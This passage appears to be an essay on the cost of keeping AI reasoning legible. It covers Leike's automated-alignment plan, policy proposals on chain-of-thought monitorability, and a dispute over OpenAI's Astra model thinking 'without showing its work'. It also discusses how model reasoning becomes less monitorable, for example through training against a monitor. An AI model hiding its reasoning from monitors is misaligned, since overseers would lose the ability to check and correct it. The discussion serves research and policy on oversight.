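The main objection is that research labs compete on speed as well. Leike's claim that alignment shouldn't be a competition describes how labs ought to behave, but a lab that must finish its safety research before releasing a model has a commercial reason to hurry. If its supply of chips is fixed, a 10-fold tax could turn one month of automated research into ten months. Leike accepted that delay still matters, because if alignment falls behind, the only alternative is to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate. Clark reports that in 2026, about 1,337 employees of AI companies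 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request for outside help suggests they didn't expect their employers to slow down alone.

Legibility matters more to the plan in Leike's more recent post, *Alignment is not solved*, and time is scarcer. The goal is to build an AI researcher about as good as human alignment researchers and let it work out how to align more capable systems. Leike expects people to be able to check the first step because they can understand research in their own field. They would lose that safeguard if the automated researcher's work were too hard to follow. But Leike also writes that AI has begun to improve itself and that there may not be much time. Capability is valuable to safety researchers too. In an informal poll Leike mentions, alignment managers were willing to give up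 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

A reader argues in a comment below the post that automated research involves small judgments throughout, such as what to plot and which results look interesting, and that there are too many for anyone to double-check. If the same few models make them all, the judgments may also share the same errors. Legible work would make each check easier, but people would still have to choose what to check.

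### Paying to keep reasoning monitorable

More recent discussion of who should bear the tax has mostly concerned monitorability. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that developers may eventually need to accept a monitorability tax to deploy models safely, as the models improve and people use them where more is at stake. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) treats this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each could fear losing to a rival that didn't. The size of the tax relative to the benefit to society determines whether voluntary agreements would be enough or whether domestic or international rules are needed. This fits Leike's argument about markets, which applies only without enforced common standards. A 10 percent tax borne by every company doesn't make any of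 them more expensive than its competitors.

OpenAI's Astra model turned this into a practical dispute. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. The technique can make a smaller, cheaper model perform better, so avoiding it would have a commercial cost. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests it still has to write down much of its reasoning. Some critics thought no company should take even a small step like this, because it weakens the norm against trading monitorability for performance. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper asking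 developers to report such changes.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish how they plan to make this trade-off and to report, with outside verification, how much reasoning their models' designs allow without a written trace. The reports would cover internal models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, partly because a design is easier to abandon early in its development. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues more firmly that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI. That would make scrutiny a requirement instead of something to weigh against capability, though regulators would still have to decide how much scrutiny is enough.

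Developers could also try to reduce the tax. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It needs no labeled examples and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three. A wrong answer with matching reasoning could still score well, so the legibility tax might still apply when someone needs to check whether the answer is right.
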